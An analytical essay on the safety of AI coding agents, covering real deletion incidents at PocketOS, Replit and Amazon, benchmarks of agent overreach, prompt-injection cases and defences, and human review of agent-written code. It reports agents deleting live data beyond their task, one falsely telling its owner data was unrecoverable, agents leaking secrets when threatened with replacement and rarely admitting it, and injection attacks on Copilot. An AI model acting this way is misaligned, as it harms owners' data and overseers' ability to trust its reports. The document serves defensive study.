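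Railway recovered the data within days. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. He also explained that the agent's deletion took effect immediately because it went through the API, whereas customers had 48 hours to cancel when they deleted a volume on Railway's website. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and to deletions of backups. Railway (2026) told customers that the change would stop "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from destroying data in one step.

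PocketOS could not have counted on the recovery. On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss, another Railway customer lost a volume and asked for help in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum. An employee replied that deletions through the API were permanent. Even now, an agent with a database password can destroy everything inside the database without triggering Railway's new 48-hour undo. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had wiped a database's contents but left its volume in place asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The customer was told that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume.

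Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to the whole account. Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because none of those he lists limits its holder to one kind of operation, such as editing domains. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could probably still have deleted the live volume.

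Many people blamed Crane. Information Age reports that some said on social media he had given the agent too much access, and he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it." In another thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply to sungkhum said customers would be fine if they didn't leave a live key "in a random file like this guy did". Whoever was to blame, an agent that can search a disk has access to the tokens on it, so Crane's distinction offers no protection.

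Crane's strongest proposal is that destructive actions should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. A box that asks the user to type "DELETE" helps a person who clicked the wrong button, but an agent can type the word. An approval sent to the owner's phone would work better if the agent could not read or answer it.

### What the "confession" can tell us

Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied with several paragraphs of apparent remorse, including "I violated every principle I was given". It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession and "the agent on the record". Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, told ITPro that the explanation was revealing.

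The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. A language model answers "why did you do it?" as it answers any other question, by generating text that fits the conversation so far, not by consulting a recording of its earlier computation. That conversation contained the rules, the deletion and a question from an angry owner, so an apology linking the damage to broken rules was likely whatever caused the deletion.

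Some of the agent's "confession" can still be checked. The logs should show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had looked up which environment the volume belonged to. The rule that the agent quoted against itself forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on the history of a project's code. The deletion was not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although its spirit plainly did. The "confession" leaves out this difference.

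The claim about guessing matters more, and a rerun with the volume clearly labelled as live would test it better than questioning the agent again. Either way, the agent overreached by using a token that PocketOS had created for another purpose.

### Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, but the agent deleted his live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than 1,200 records.

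The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. An owner who believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data, which is a good reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own accident.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the deletion should never have been possible. He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything. Replit (2025) also announced in October that it would keep deleted databases for seven days.

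The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a live system the previous December. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment, and a service used by customers was down for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending in one region, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected its cloud business. In March, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the company said AI tools had been involved in only one recent incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal document.

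Amazon called the deletion "user error, not AI error," but it involved both. Amazon is right that the permissions made the deletion possible, but the agent still chose to delete the environment. An engineer with the same permissions could have done so too, though most engineers would hesitate to delete an environment to make a change. Amazon's remedy addressed the permissions by requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

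The agents' credentials did not reflect the limits their owners had in mind. PocketOS thought of the job as a staging task, Lemkin had announced a freeze, and Amazon expected the engineer's role to be narrower.

### How a small risk adds up

Suppose, using an invented figure, that the shop's agent has a 0.1% chance of making a destructive error each time it runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a destructive error is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the shop has about a 63% chance of at least one. A team that starts 20 runs a day would reach 1,000 in 50 days.

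Suppose also that permanently losing the database would cost $200,000, while losing it for an afternoon before restoring it would cost $2,000. The shop can expect one error per 1,000 runs, so a perfect undo cuts the expected loss over those runs from $200,000 to $2,000, although the chance of at least one error is still 63%.

In practice, undo sometimes fails, perhaps because nobody notices the problem within 48 hours. If it fails one time in twenty, the expected loss is $11,900, of which $10,000 comes from the failures. The shop would gain far more from testing its backups than from making restoration faster.

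Removing access makes a destructive error less likely. If only 50 of the 1,000 runs need a credential for the live system, and the agent cannot get one in the other 950, the chance of at least one destructive error falls to about 5%. Undo then limits the damage from any error that still occurs.

The 63% figure depends on runs being independent, and often they aren't, because they share a model, a set of instructions and any access tokens left on the disk. Suppose that one company in ten has a stray token, that agents there make a destructive error in 1% of runs, and that agents elsewhere never do. The average is still 0.1% per run, but a randomly chosen company has only about a 10% chance of a destructive error in 1,000 runs, while a company with a stray token can expect ten unless it finds the token. In that case, a long record without accidents is reassuring only until the set-up changes,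 for example when a colleague saves a new key. An attacker who plants malicious instructions where many agents will read them could also make many runs fail together.

### What the incident databases count

No public source gives the real figure to use in place of 0.1%. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions of files and databases, cyber intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. A risk estimate would also need the number of runs that ended without incident and the errors that companies fixed quietly, and a list of incidents leaves out both.

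Other catalogues have very different totals. The Agent Incident Registry has 487 records, including attacks that researchers only demonstrated, which it marks separately from cases of real harm. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has 44 and excludes tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The security company Manifold counted 59 between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. What counts as one incident also varies. Mawson mentions a single OpenAI disclosure of 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, which exceeds the number of entries in the Vienna database.

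Disclosure is poor even for the known incidents. Manifold found that companies took a median of 70 days to report an incident, and that only 24% of reports fully explained the cause. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The databases are useful for learning how agents fail and which permissions were involved, but 30 incidents in four years are not evidence that such failures are rare.

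### What happens on ordinary tasks

Researchers can calculate how often agents misbehave in a benchmark because they choose the tasks and count every run. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) contains about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real software projects. Some tasks ask an agent to write a missing function, some to delete or move something, and some to run or test a function without changing anything else. The instructions are harmless, and the researchers look at what the agent does beyond them.

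The researchers score the agent on 11 measures. Four concern the code, such as whether the agent altered parts it should have preserved. Four count the files the agent wrongly created, read, updated or deleted. Two cover unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up and excessive use of resources, and the last is failure to complete the task. Software checks most of these by comparing files before and after the run, but a language model judges four from the logs. On a sample of 200 runs, the model agreed with human reviewers more than 90% of the time on three of those four, but only 72% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task.

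The study's figures for wrongful deletion are more useful for judging danger than its figures for reading files. Agents mishandled reading in up to 98.5% of cases, but that measure combines reading too little with reading too much, so it is hard to tell how much danger it reflects. On the file-management tasks, agents deleted something they should have kept in 3.5% to 24% of cases, depending on the agent and model. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 12%. Some of these errors came from tasks in which the agent had to work out which file didn't belong, and it removed the wrong one. On tasks that only asked for new code, agents almost never deleted anything they should have kept.

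The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The comparison between scaffolds will probably stay relevant longer. Agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's set-up in 53% of running and testing tasks under the OpenHands scaffold and 5% under Agno. But Agno also failed nearly all of those tasks, so its low figure is not a reason to choose it.

Do and colleagues then tried several remedies on two scaffolds, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The misbehaviour figures below are averages over all 11 measures, in per cent:

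| Remedy | smolagents: misbehaviour | smolagents: tasks failed | OpenHands: misbehaviour | OpenHands: tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 32.1 | 18.2 | 40.1 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 13.0 | 44.0 | 17.0 | 46.9 |
| Five narrow tools, always available | 10.5 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.8 |
| Rules and tools selected for each task | 6.1 | 23.9 | 12.3 | 24.8 |

Written rules barely reduced misbehaviour and made the agents worse at their tasks. This supports Crane's complaint that a prompt is advice and can't enforce anything. Selecting tools for each task worked best, but a newer model made the selection, so part of the improvement may come from having a better model read the request. In OpenHands, adding narrow tools did little to limit what the agents could do, because they could still use the general file editor and command line instead.

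### Whether narrow access defeats the purpose

People delegate work so that they don't have to plan every step. If the employee already knew which two files caused the tax error, she would hardly need an agent to find them. An agent that stops whenever it lacks access hands the work back to her, and she may start approving every request without reading it. Tight limits can even encourage workarounds. The PocketOS agent searched for a token after a credential failed.

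The benchmark gives this objection some support. With smolagents, five fixed tools raised the failure rate from 32% to 53%, which is a very bad trade-off. But the results also suggest that control doesn't always hurt performance. Selecting tools for each task lowered failures on both scaffolds. So did Progent, an existing system that enforces hard permission limits while the agent runs. With it, 29% of tasks failed on smolagents and 30% on OpenHands. The judge was unreliable on task completion, so the small improvement on smolagents may be noise, but there is no sign that Progent made failures much more common.

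Agents also seem to overstep less when they ask before acting. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 harmless tasks and counted how often agents did something outside the user's request. In one task, the user asked for help tidying a folder containing some rubbish and the only copy of a set of live credentials, and three of four agents deleted the credentials. Overall, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs with their permission checks switched off. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5%. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents, so the rates don't carry over to everyday work. They scored overstepping separately from finishing the task, so the lower rate doesn't show how much useful work the user got in return for the interruptions.

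The prompt matters too. In tests on paired tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without that passage. A clear statement of scope takes little effort and is worth including, but it may not be enough, since PocketOS also had written safety rules.

For most coding work, a user can get nearly all the benefit of delegation while letting the agent work freely only inside a copy that nobody else depends on. There it can read all the code, try bad ideas and break the tests without asking. The limits apply when its work leaves the copy. In the shop's case, they mean that an employee has to release the finished fix herself. Often the limits add no extra work. PocketOS only wanted its token for editing domains, so a token that could do nothing else would have been just as convenient.

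Some jobs require the live system, such as moving a customer database or repairing a service that has already failed. For these, the owner can issue a credential that covers one system and expires within hours, take a backup the agent cannot reach, and have someone watch. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. This limits what an agent can do through the connection, but an agent that also has a command line and an old token on the disk can bypass it. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

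## When an agent reads text written by strangers

The agents at PocketOS and Replit did damage while working for their owners. An agent can also do damage on behalf of a stranger whose text it reads. Suppose the online shop lets its coding agent read the bug reports that customers send through the website. Anybody can fill in the form, so somebody could submit a "report" telling the agent to copy the shop's passwords to another site. This attack is called prompt injection, and it can succeed without anybody breaking into the shop's systems, even when every tool works as designed.

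### Why the model can't reliably separate data from instructions

Databases once had a very similar weakness. Programs used to paste whatever a customer typed into a web form straight into a database command, so a customer who typed part of a command could get the database to run it. The standard fix is to send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data, even if it contains a command.

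Nobody has found an equally dependable fix for language models, because a model receives everything as one sequence of text. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, keeps the user's request, the standing instructions and the output of tools in separate messages, but the server then merges them into "a single text prompt", according to the security researcher Michael Stepankin, quoted in The Stack. Developers can mark where each message begins and train the model to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. This makes the model less likely to obey a stranger, but software doesn't enforce that priority.

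Clearer markers would not be enough, because an agent often has to act on what it reads. If a customer writes "pay with a gift card, then look at the total" in a bug report, the agent should follow those steps to reproduce the fault. Since it can't ignore every instruction, it has to judge which ones serve the task. A stranger can word a harmful instruction so that it seems to serve the task too.

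The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022. In February 2023, a month before OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues published *Not What You've Signed Up For*, the first full account of the danger to models with tools. They described how a stranger could plant instructions where a model would later retrieve them, without talking to the model, and called this indirect prompt injection. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat and other systems, and warned that planted text could steal data, spread between systems and control how a model called other services.

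When a chatbot without tools follows a planted instruction, it gives a bad answer, which the user may notice. When an agent follows one, the scaffold carries it out with the user's credentials, and the receiving server can't detect that a stranger wrote the instruction.

The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) describes a case very close to the shop's. Codespaces is GitHub's online coding environment, and a developer can open one directly from an issue (a bug report or request). When a developer did this, the built-in assistant, Copilot, automatically received the issue's description as a prompt. A malicious issue could therefore make Copilot leak a token with privileged access to the project. The developer only had to open the environment, and would have had no reason to think that doing so let whoever wrote the issue give Copilot instructions.

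### Where defences stand

Developers train models to resist planted instructions and add filters to detect them. These measures stop many known attacks, but an attacker can study a defence and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety for a company whose bug report form is open to everyone.

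In 2026, a single prompt injection could still make coding agents from three vendors leak secrets, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. The agents included Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. GitHub has a good safeguard against this: by default, it withholds a project's secrets from changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the code. But most agent integrations need those secrets to work, so people use a setting that makes them available.

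Attacks can also pass between agents. In tests by Microsoft Research, one malicious message travelled from agent to agent, extracted private data at each step and drew in agents that had no part in the original exchange. Some agent networks showed early signs of becoming more resistant, but the researchers call defence an open challenge.

The more dependable defences are designed to limit the damage when an agent obeys a stranger, since it sometimes will. Willison (2024) described one in Copilot Chat, which could read both private code and text from strangers, and could display images from any website. A request for an image can carry data to the site that hosts it, so GitHub blocked images from untrusted sites. This removed one way for private data to leak, although the model was still as easy to fool as before.

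### Willison's three-part test

In June 2025 Willison turned this reasoning into a test for any agent. He asked whether it has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and has a way to send data out. An agent with all three, a combination he called "the lethal trifecta", can leak private data to a stranger. The owner can apply the test by looking at how the agent is set up, without estimating how often attacks on the model will succeed.

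The shop's agent fails the test if it reads bug reports, holds the keys for releasing software to the live server, and can open web pages. The shop can remove any one of these capabilities, but losing some would be much more disruptive than losing others.

| What the shop removes | How it does so | What it costs | What a hostile report could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Keeps deployment keys and customer records out of the agent's reach | An employee has to release each fix | Put bad code in a proposed fix, or leak the source code |
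| Untrusted content | Has staff rewrite every report and blocks outside web pages | Staff do much of the work the agent was meant to save | Very little, unless staff copy the harmful text |
| A way to send data out | Blocks the web and every other outgoing channel | The agent can't look up unfamiliar errors | Make the agent misuse the keys on the shop's own server |

The shop should remove the deployment keys first. A key is private data, but it also lets the agent change the live server, so a hostile report could lead the agent to deploy bad code without sending anything out. Willison's test is about theft and does not cover this kind of damage. An agent that passes the test because it has no web access can still wreck a system it has the keys to. Having an employee release each fix takes a few minutes and is already good practice under the principle of least privilege.

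Even after the shop removes the keys, the source code is still exposed, which may not matter much if the code is public. If the code is secret, the shop also needs to restrict the agent's web access. It could save copies of the documentation the agent uses most, or allow only a short list of sites. It needs to choose those sites carefully, because the agent could send data out through a site that lets visitors post messages, or through a pull request to a public project, which anyone can read.

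The shop could use two agents, one that reads the reports and another that holds the keys, but this works only if very little passes between them. A free-text summary from the first agent can contain the stranger's instruction. The shop could instead have the first agent fill in fixed fields, such as an error code and a page name, and have ordinary software reject anything else. The second agent would then know less about each fault and would probably fix fewer.

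Companies also need to monitor what information their agents send out. *How AI agents are leaking your secrets* (Wilczek, 2026) reports that monitoring since March 2026 has found autonomous agents leaking credentials onto the open internet. Wilczek argues that security firms have concentrated on scanning what people install in their agents, and that nobody systematically looks for secrets after they leak. Finding a leaked key quickly is important because the key can do no further harm once its owner cancels it.

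### Agents that trade secrets for help

Strangers can sometimes manipulate an agent by openly offering help, without hiding an instruction in the text. AE Studio, a company that researches AI alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), tested this in an experiment that the press reported in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, nine coding agents had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each had a secret token and an explicit instruction not to share it. They could visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution, but to get in they first had to post the token and run a setup script from an unknown source.

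In 181 trials with this "swarm", agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With ordinary help forums, the figures were 2% and 0%. The researchers also told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the others.

Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists nine models: three from OpenAI, two from the Chinese company Z.ai, and one each from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They differed a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both are cheaper open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief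 scientist, finds this result worrying because many start-ups choose such models to save money.

Few agents reported what they had done without being asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, 8 told their users unprompted, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These counts must include runs outside the 181 swarm trials, since 15% of 181 is only 27 and 24% is 43. The results suggest that an owner should ask specific questions after a job ("did you share a credential?") instead of relying on the agent's summary. The owner should also check the log, because eight agents that had run the script did not admit it when asked.

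The experiment shows that a written instruction to keep a secret is not enough to stop some current models from leaking it. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents leak secrets in ordinary work, because it was an internal hackathon built around one faulty service, with a forum designed to tempt the agents. The 181 trials averaged about 20 for each of the nine models, too few to rank them precisely. Even a model that refused 50 times out of 50 could have a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The results also can't separate the effect of a low price from that of open weights, or from other differences in how the companies trained their models.

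It is also unclear how much the swarm itself mattered, since its agents combined the pressure of numbers with an offer of help and a demand for payment. An X post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026) describes 49 further runs in which the agents found only leftover notes. In these, 59% signed up to the forum, three posted the token and five ran the script. If that account is right, some agents will do these things even when no other agents are active, though at lower rates.

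The hackathon's sponsor, the AI Alignment Foundation, does not provide an independent check on these findings. AE Studio founded the non-profit and markets its own alignment research to the US government, so it has an interest in showing that present safeguards fail. This is a reason for another group to repeat the test, which would be easy because the set-up is simple.

Some developers now train agents to cooperate with one another, which could make those agents more easily persuaded by offers from strangers' agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents they can message, and raises the possibility that outsiders could trick such models into working against their users. AE Studio's results give this worry little support so far, since the model that refused every time was OpenAI's. But agents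 already meet outside the laboratory, on sites that can have ordinary security flaws. According to The Hacker News, researchers disclosed in January 2026 that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had left its database open and exposed 35,000 email addresses.

### Malware in packages and settings files

Much of the text a coding agent reads comes from software packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, moved through these packages. SC Media, in a summary produced with the security organisation OWASP, reports that the first wave compromised more than 170 packages. A later one put back doors into 32 packages from the software company Red Hat and led GitHub to disable 73 of Microsoft's repositories (stores of project code).

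The malware therefore reached roughly 200 packages, assuming that the two lists don't overlap. Those in the first wave had more than 518 million downloads in total, which reflects how widely people use them, but the number of infected machines could be far smaller. The victims included OpenAI, which confirmed that the malware had compromised two employees' devices and that the attackers had stolen a limited amount of credential material.

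The malware also used the configuration files of AI coding assistants, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor. An assistant loads the settings and standing instructions in these files when somebody opens a project, so a malicious change to one can give the malware another chance to run. Some of these settings can start commands without any decision by the model, so those commands could run even if the model resisted every prompt injection. A team should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to its code.

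### Whether trusting a folder counts as consent

Coding tools often handle this risk by asking the user what to trust. VS Code's Workspace Trust feature switches off Copilot Chat in folders the user has not marked as trusted. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, also asks for trust when it starts. Vendors then tend to treat what happens in a trusted folder as the user's choice. The security company Tenable found that a file's name could carry a prompt injection into Copilot Chat. Microsoft replied in October 2025 that this was not a vulnerability, because it fitted the intended design of workspace trust, according to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*.

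GitHub gave a similar answer about Copilot CLI in early 2026. The security company PromptArmor had shown that planted text could make the agent download and run malware, with no action by the user beyond the first query. According to PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware*, GitHub confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", and said it might make the tool stricter in future.

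GitHub has a reasonable case for its position. Opening a stranger's project has always been risky, because building or testing a program means running its author's code. A user who tells Copilot to trust a folder has accepted that risk, and would have been just as exposed by running the project's tests by hand. Asking about every file would also encourage people to approve requests without reading them.

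PromptArmor objects that the user never approved the download. Copilot CLI has a separate check that is supposed to ask before a command contacts an outside site, and the commands in the demonstration got past it. I think PromptArmor has the better argument. The second check gave users good reason to believe that trusting a folder did not also approve outside access. When that check fails, GitHub can't fairly treat the decision to trust the folder as permission for everything.

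Consent also depends on what the person understood. GitHub described the problem as a known issue, but a user who had just clicked "trust" probably did not know about it. Refusing is not always realistic either. In VS Code, a developer has to trust an unfamiliar project before using Copilot Chat to work out whether it is safe.

A person who asks an agent to read a web page has accepted the page as a source of information, at most, just as opening a page in a browser doesn't give its author permission to run commands on the reader's computer. A vendor may fairly treat trust in a folder as consent to run that project's own code, if it says so plainly. The vendor should not extend that consent to whatever the agent reads along the way, particularly when it could strengthen a check once for all its users. Whether the vendor owes compensation to people it harms is a separate legal question.

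### People who never chose the agent

Even a fully informed user can consent only for herself. The bug reports at the online shop contain customers' names, addresses and orders. These customers agreed to buy something, and most of them don't know that an agent reads their reports or that a stranger's report could make the agent reveal this information.

Personal assistants hold even more of other people's data. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and can manage email and chat apps such as Signal and WhatsApp. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) reports that many users had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that an outsider could use a misconfigured page to read months of private messages and attachments, "everything the agent has seen".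 That includes messages other people sent to the owner. A friend who chose Signal for its privacy gets much less of it if the recipient's agent keeps a readable copy.

A badly configured page was enough to cause that leak, but agents can also give data away when strangers ask for it. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave agents their own email accounts, storage and access to a computer system on an isolated server. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks attacking them, according to a summary titled *AI Agents Given Real System Access Failed Spectacularly*. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners and disclosed sensitive information. The case studies show that this can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

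Requiring consent from everyone whose data an agent might read would be too strict. Nobody could then use an agent to sort email, and people have long let secretaries and ordinary software handle letters from others. But a stranger can't normally redirect a secretary with a cleverly worded letter, and might redirect an agent that way. The agent's owner should therefore take precautions that the people whose data is in the messages can't take for themselves, such as not giving an agent that reads private correspondence free access to the web.

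Some precautions take almost no effort. The shop can use ordinary software to remove names and addresses from bug reports before its agent reads them, since the agent can find the cause of an overcharge without knowing who the customer was.

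## What human review of agent-written code can and cannot ensure

Many of the precautions described so far depend on a person checking the agent's work at the end. At the online shop, colleagues check the agent's pull request and an employee releases the fix. How much this protects customers depends on what those people can find out before they approve the change, and on how many other changes are waiting for review.

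### Approving a change and controlling it

The difference between approving an action and controlling it is important in the debate about autonomous weapons. By 2018 many states and campaigners wanted such weapons to stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what that required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, which are meant to apply to civilian systems too. It argues that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because someone may be able to stop a system but lack the information to judge when to, as when the job amounts to "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

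Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also do so if circumstances were different, so getting the right result once is not enough. In one of their examples, an image classifier seems to tell wolves from huskies but actually detects snow in the background. It does well on its usual pictures, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

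The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and cause, and that others may fairly hold that person to account for it. No single person meets both parts if a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commander, who accepts it but overestimates the weapon.

Suppose the shop's agent submits 2,000 lines of code for a new page that shows customers their past orders. An employee opens the page, finds her own test orders, sees that all the tests pass, skims the code and approves it.

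If the page had also let any customer open a stranger's orders, she would still have approved it, because she looked only at her own. Under the tracking condition, her approval therefore gave her no control over that fault. She would probably have rejected a page that showed the wrong prices, so her approval gave her control over some features of the change but not others.

She meets half of the tracing condition, since she knows that colleagues and customers will hold her to account. It is less clear that she can understand the page's effects. She has all the code, but to get through it in 15 minutes she would need to read more than two lines a second. The developers of the model may know how often the model makes such errors, but they have never seen the shop.

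Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, ask whether approving a large pull request from an agent counts as meaningful control, and leave the question open. Under these two conditions, it usually doesn't count, at least for anything that the reviewer didn't check and no other safeguard covers. Other safeguards count because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a person to be directly involved in every action, so control can also come from arrangements made in advance. For example, an engineer who blocks the agent's access to customer records has more control over leaks than a colleague who approves its changes one at a time.

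### Choices that look like technical details

The code for the order page also determines how long the shop keeps personal data, what it writes to its logs, and whether the page works with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud to blind users. Cheong and colleagues use these three choices to show how agents could cause ethical fading, a term Tenbrunsel and Messick used in 2004 for people's failure to notice the moral side of a decision. The agent picks a default and the reviewer sees only code, so it's possible that nobody made the choice deliberately.

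In the shop's case, the agent might set the storage period to 3,650 days, which looks like any other number in the code. It might also write nothing about deletion, in which case the shop would keep every address forever and the reviewer would have no line to question. A line that logs each request in full would help with finding bugs, but it would also copy names and addresses into files that more staff can open. A "reorder" button might be a picture with no text label. An employee could click it with a mouse, but a blind customer using a screen reader could not find out what it does.

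A programmer writing the page by hand could make the same three mistakes, but she would have to write the logging line herself, which would give her at least one chance to ask what it records. It is unknown whether developers notice less when they work with agents, because the research on fading with AI that Cheong and colleagues cite concerned chatbots in negotiations.

Cheong and colleagues searched PhilPapers, a large index of philosophy, for peer-reviewed work on the ethics of AI agents published since 2023. They sorted the concerns in 33 papers into eight themes, including responsibility, delegation, risks and justice. From these they derived five suggestions for software teams:

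- Name the kinds of choice that an agent must refer to a person, and have each pull request list the choices that the task left open.
- Keep agents' pull requests small enough for one reviewer to read, with a second reviewer for changes that involve a named choice.
- Back up written instructions with automatic checks where possible.
- Look for changes to tests and other checks, and give those files a human owner.
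- Record which agent and settings produced each change, and who approved it.

Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested these suggestions with software teams and that no practitioner has reviewed them. Most would take little effort to try. The first has a weakness, because the agent can list only the choices it recognises, and the missing deletion rule is easy to overlook. A fixed question on every pull request, such as "does this store anything about a customer, and when does the shop delete it?", would make the reviewer check for missing code.

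### What developers tell their agents to do

Some teams already write such rules into the configuration files that their agents load. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public GitHub projects. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI Ethics Principles, checked samples by hand, and found at least one such statement in 39.4% of the files. Several of these researchers also worked on the philosophy review.

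That share is less impressive than it sounds, because the principles include security and reliability. A rule against putting passwords in shared code counts as ethics, although most programmers would call it ordinary good practice. Statements about the wellbeing of people, society or the environment appeared in only 0.6% of files. Gao and colleagues also read 93 files with statements about fairness. Many included instructions to provide translations or support for disabled users, but none mentioned discrimination.

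Of 95 files with rules about accountability, 57 told the agent to get human approval before acting, and only 15 called for a person to review what it had produced. When an agent asks to save its changes, the user has a chance to stop it, but a user who says yes hasn't necessarily looked at the changes.

Gao and colleagues did not test whether agents follow these rules, but in the benchmark results, adding written rules to the prompt barely reduced misbehaviour. Enforceable mechanisms, such as permission settings and scripts that run automatically before an action, made up only 1.4% of the files with ethical content, though the researchers may have missed some rules written as code. A team can block its agent from reading a password file, but it can't enforce "respect users' privacy" in the same way until somebody turns it into a more specific rule, such as deleting addresses after 90 days.

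Of the 15 files that dealt with crediting AI for its work, 6 included an instruction for the agent to leave no sign that it had contributed. This makes review harder, because a reviewer who doesn't know that an agent contributed to a change can't apply any special rule for agents' code.

### Security flaws in code that works

The reviewer at the shop mainly checked that the page worked, which is a poor test of security. Researchers have known this about AI-written code since at least 2021, when Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which serious security flaws were likely. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Today's models are far more capable than the version of Copilot tested then.

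AI agents still write a lot of insecure code. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with 150 known vulnerabilities, most of them from public projects. They removed the code around each one and asked an agent to write it again, in three versions: a function, a whole file, and a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a real attack on the running program succeeded.

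The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, using Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks, so between 66% and 73% of its working solutions must have been vulnerable. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on a policy nobody had stated. A model can't infer from a request for an order page which employees may see the orders or how long to keep them.

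The benchmark shows that a reviewer can't treat working code as evidence of secure code, but these figures don't estimate how much ordinary agent-written code is vulnerable. Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, and favoured the harder cases. A user who mentions security might also get better results. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was among those tested and also helped write the tests and instructions, but it ranked in the middle.

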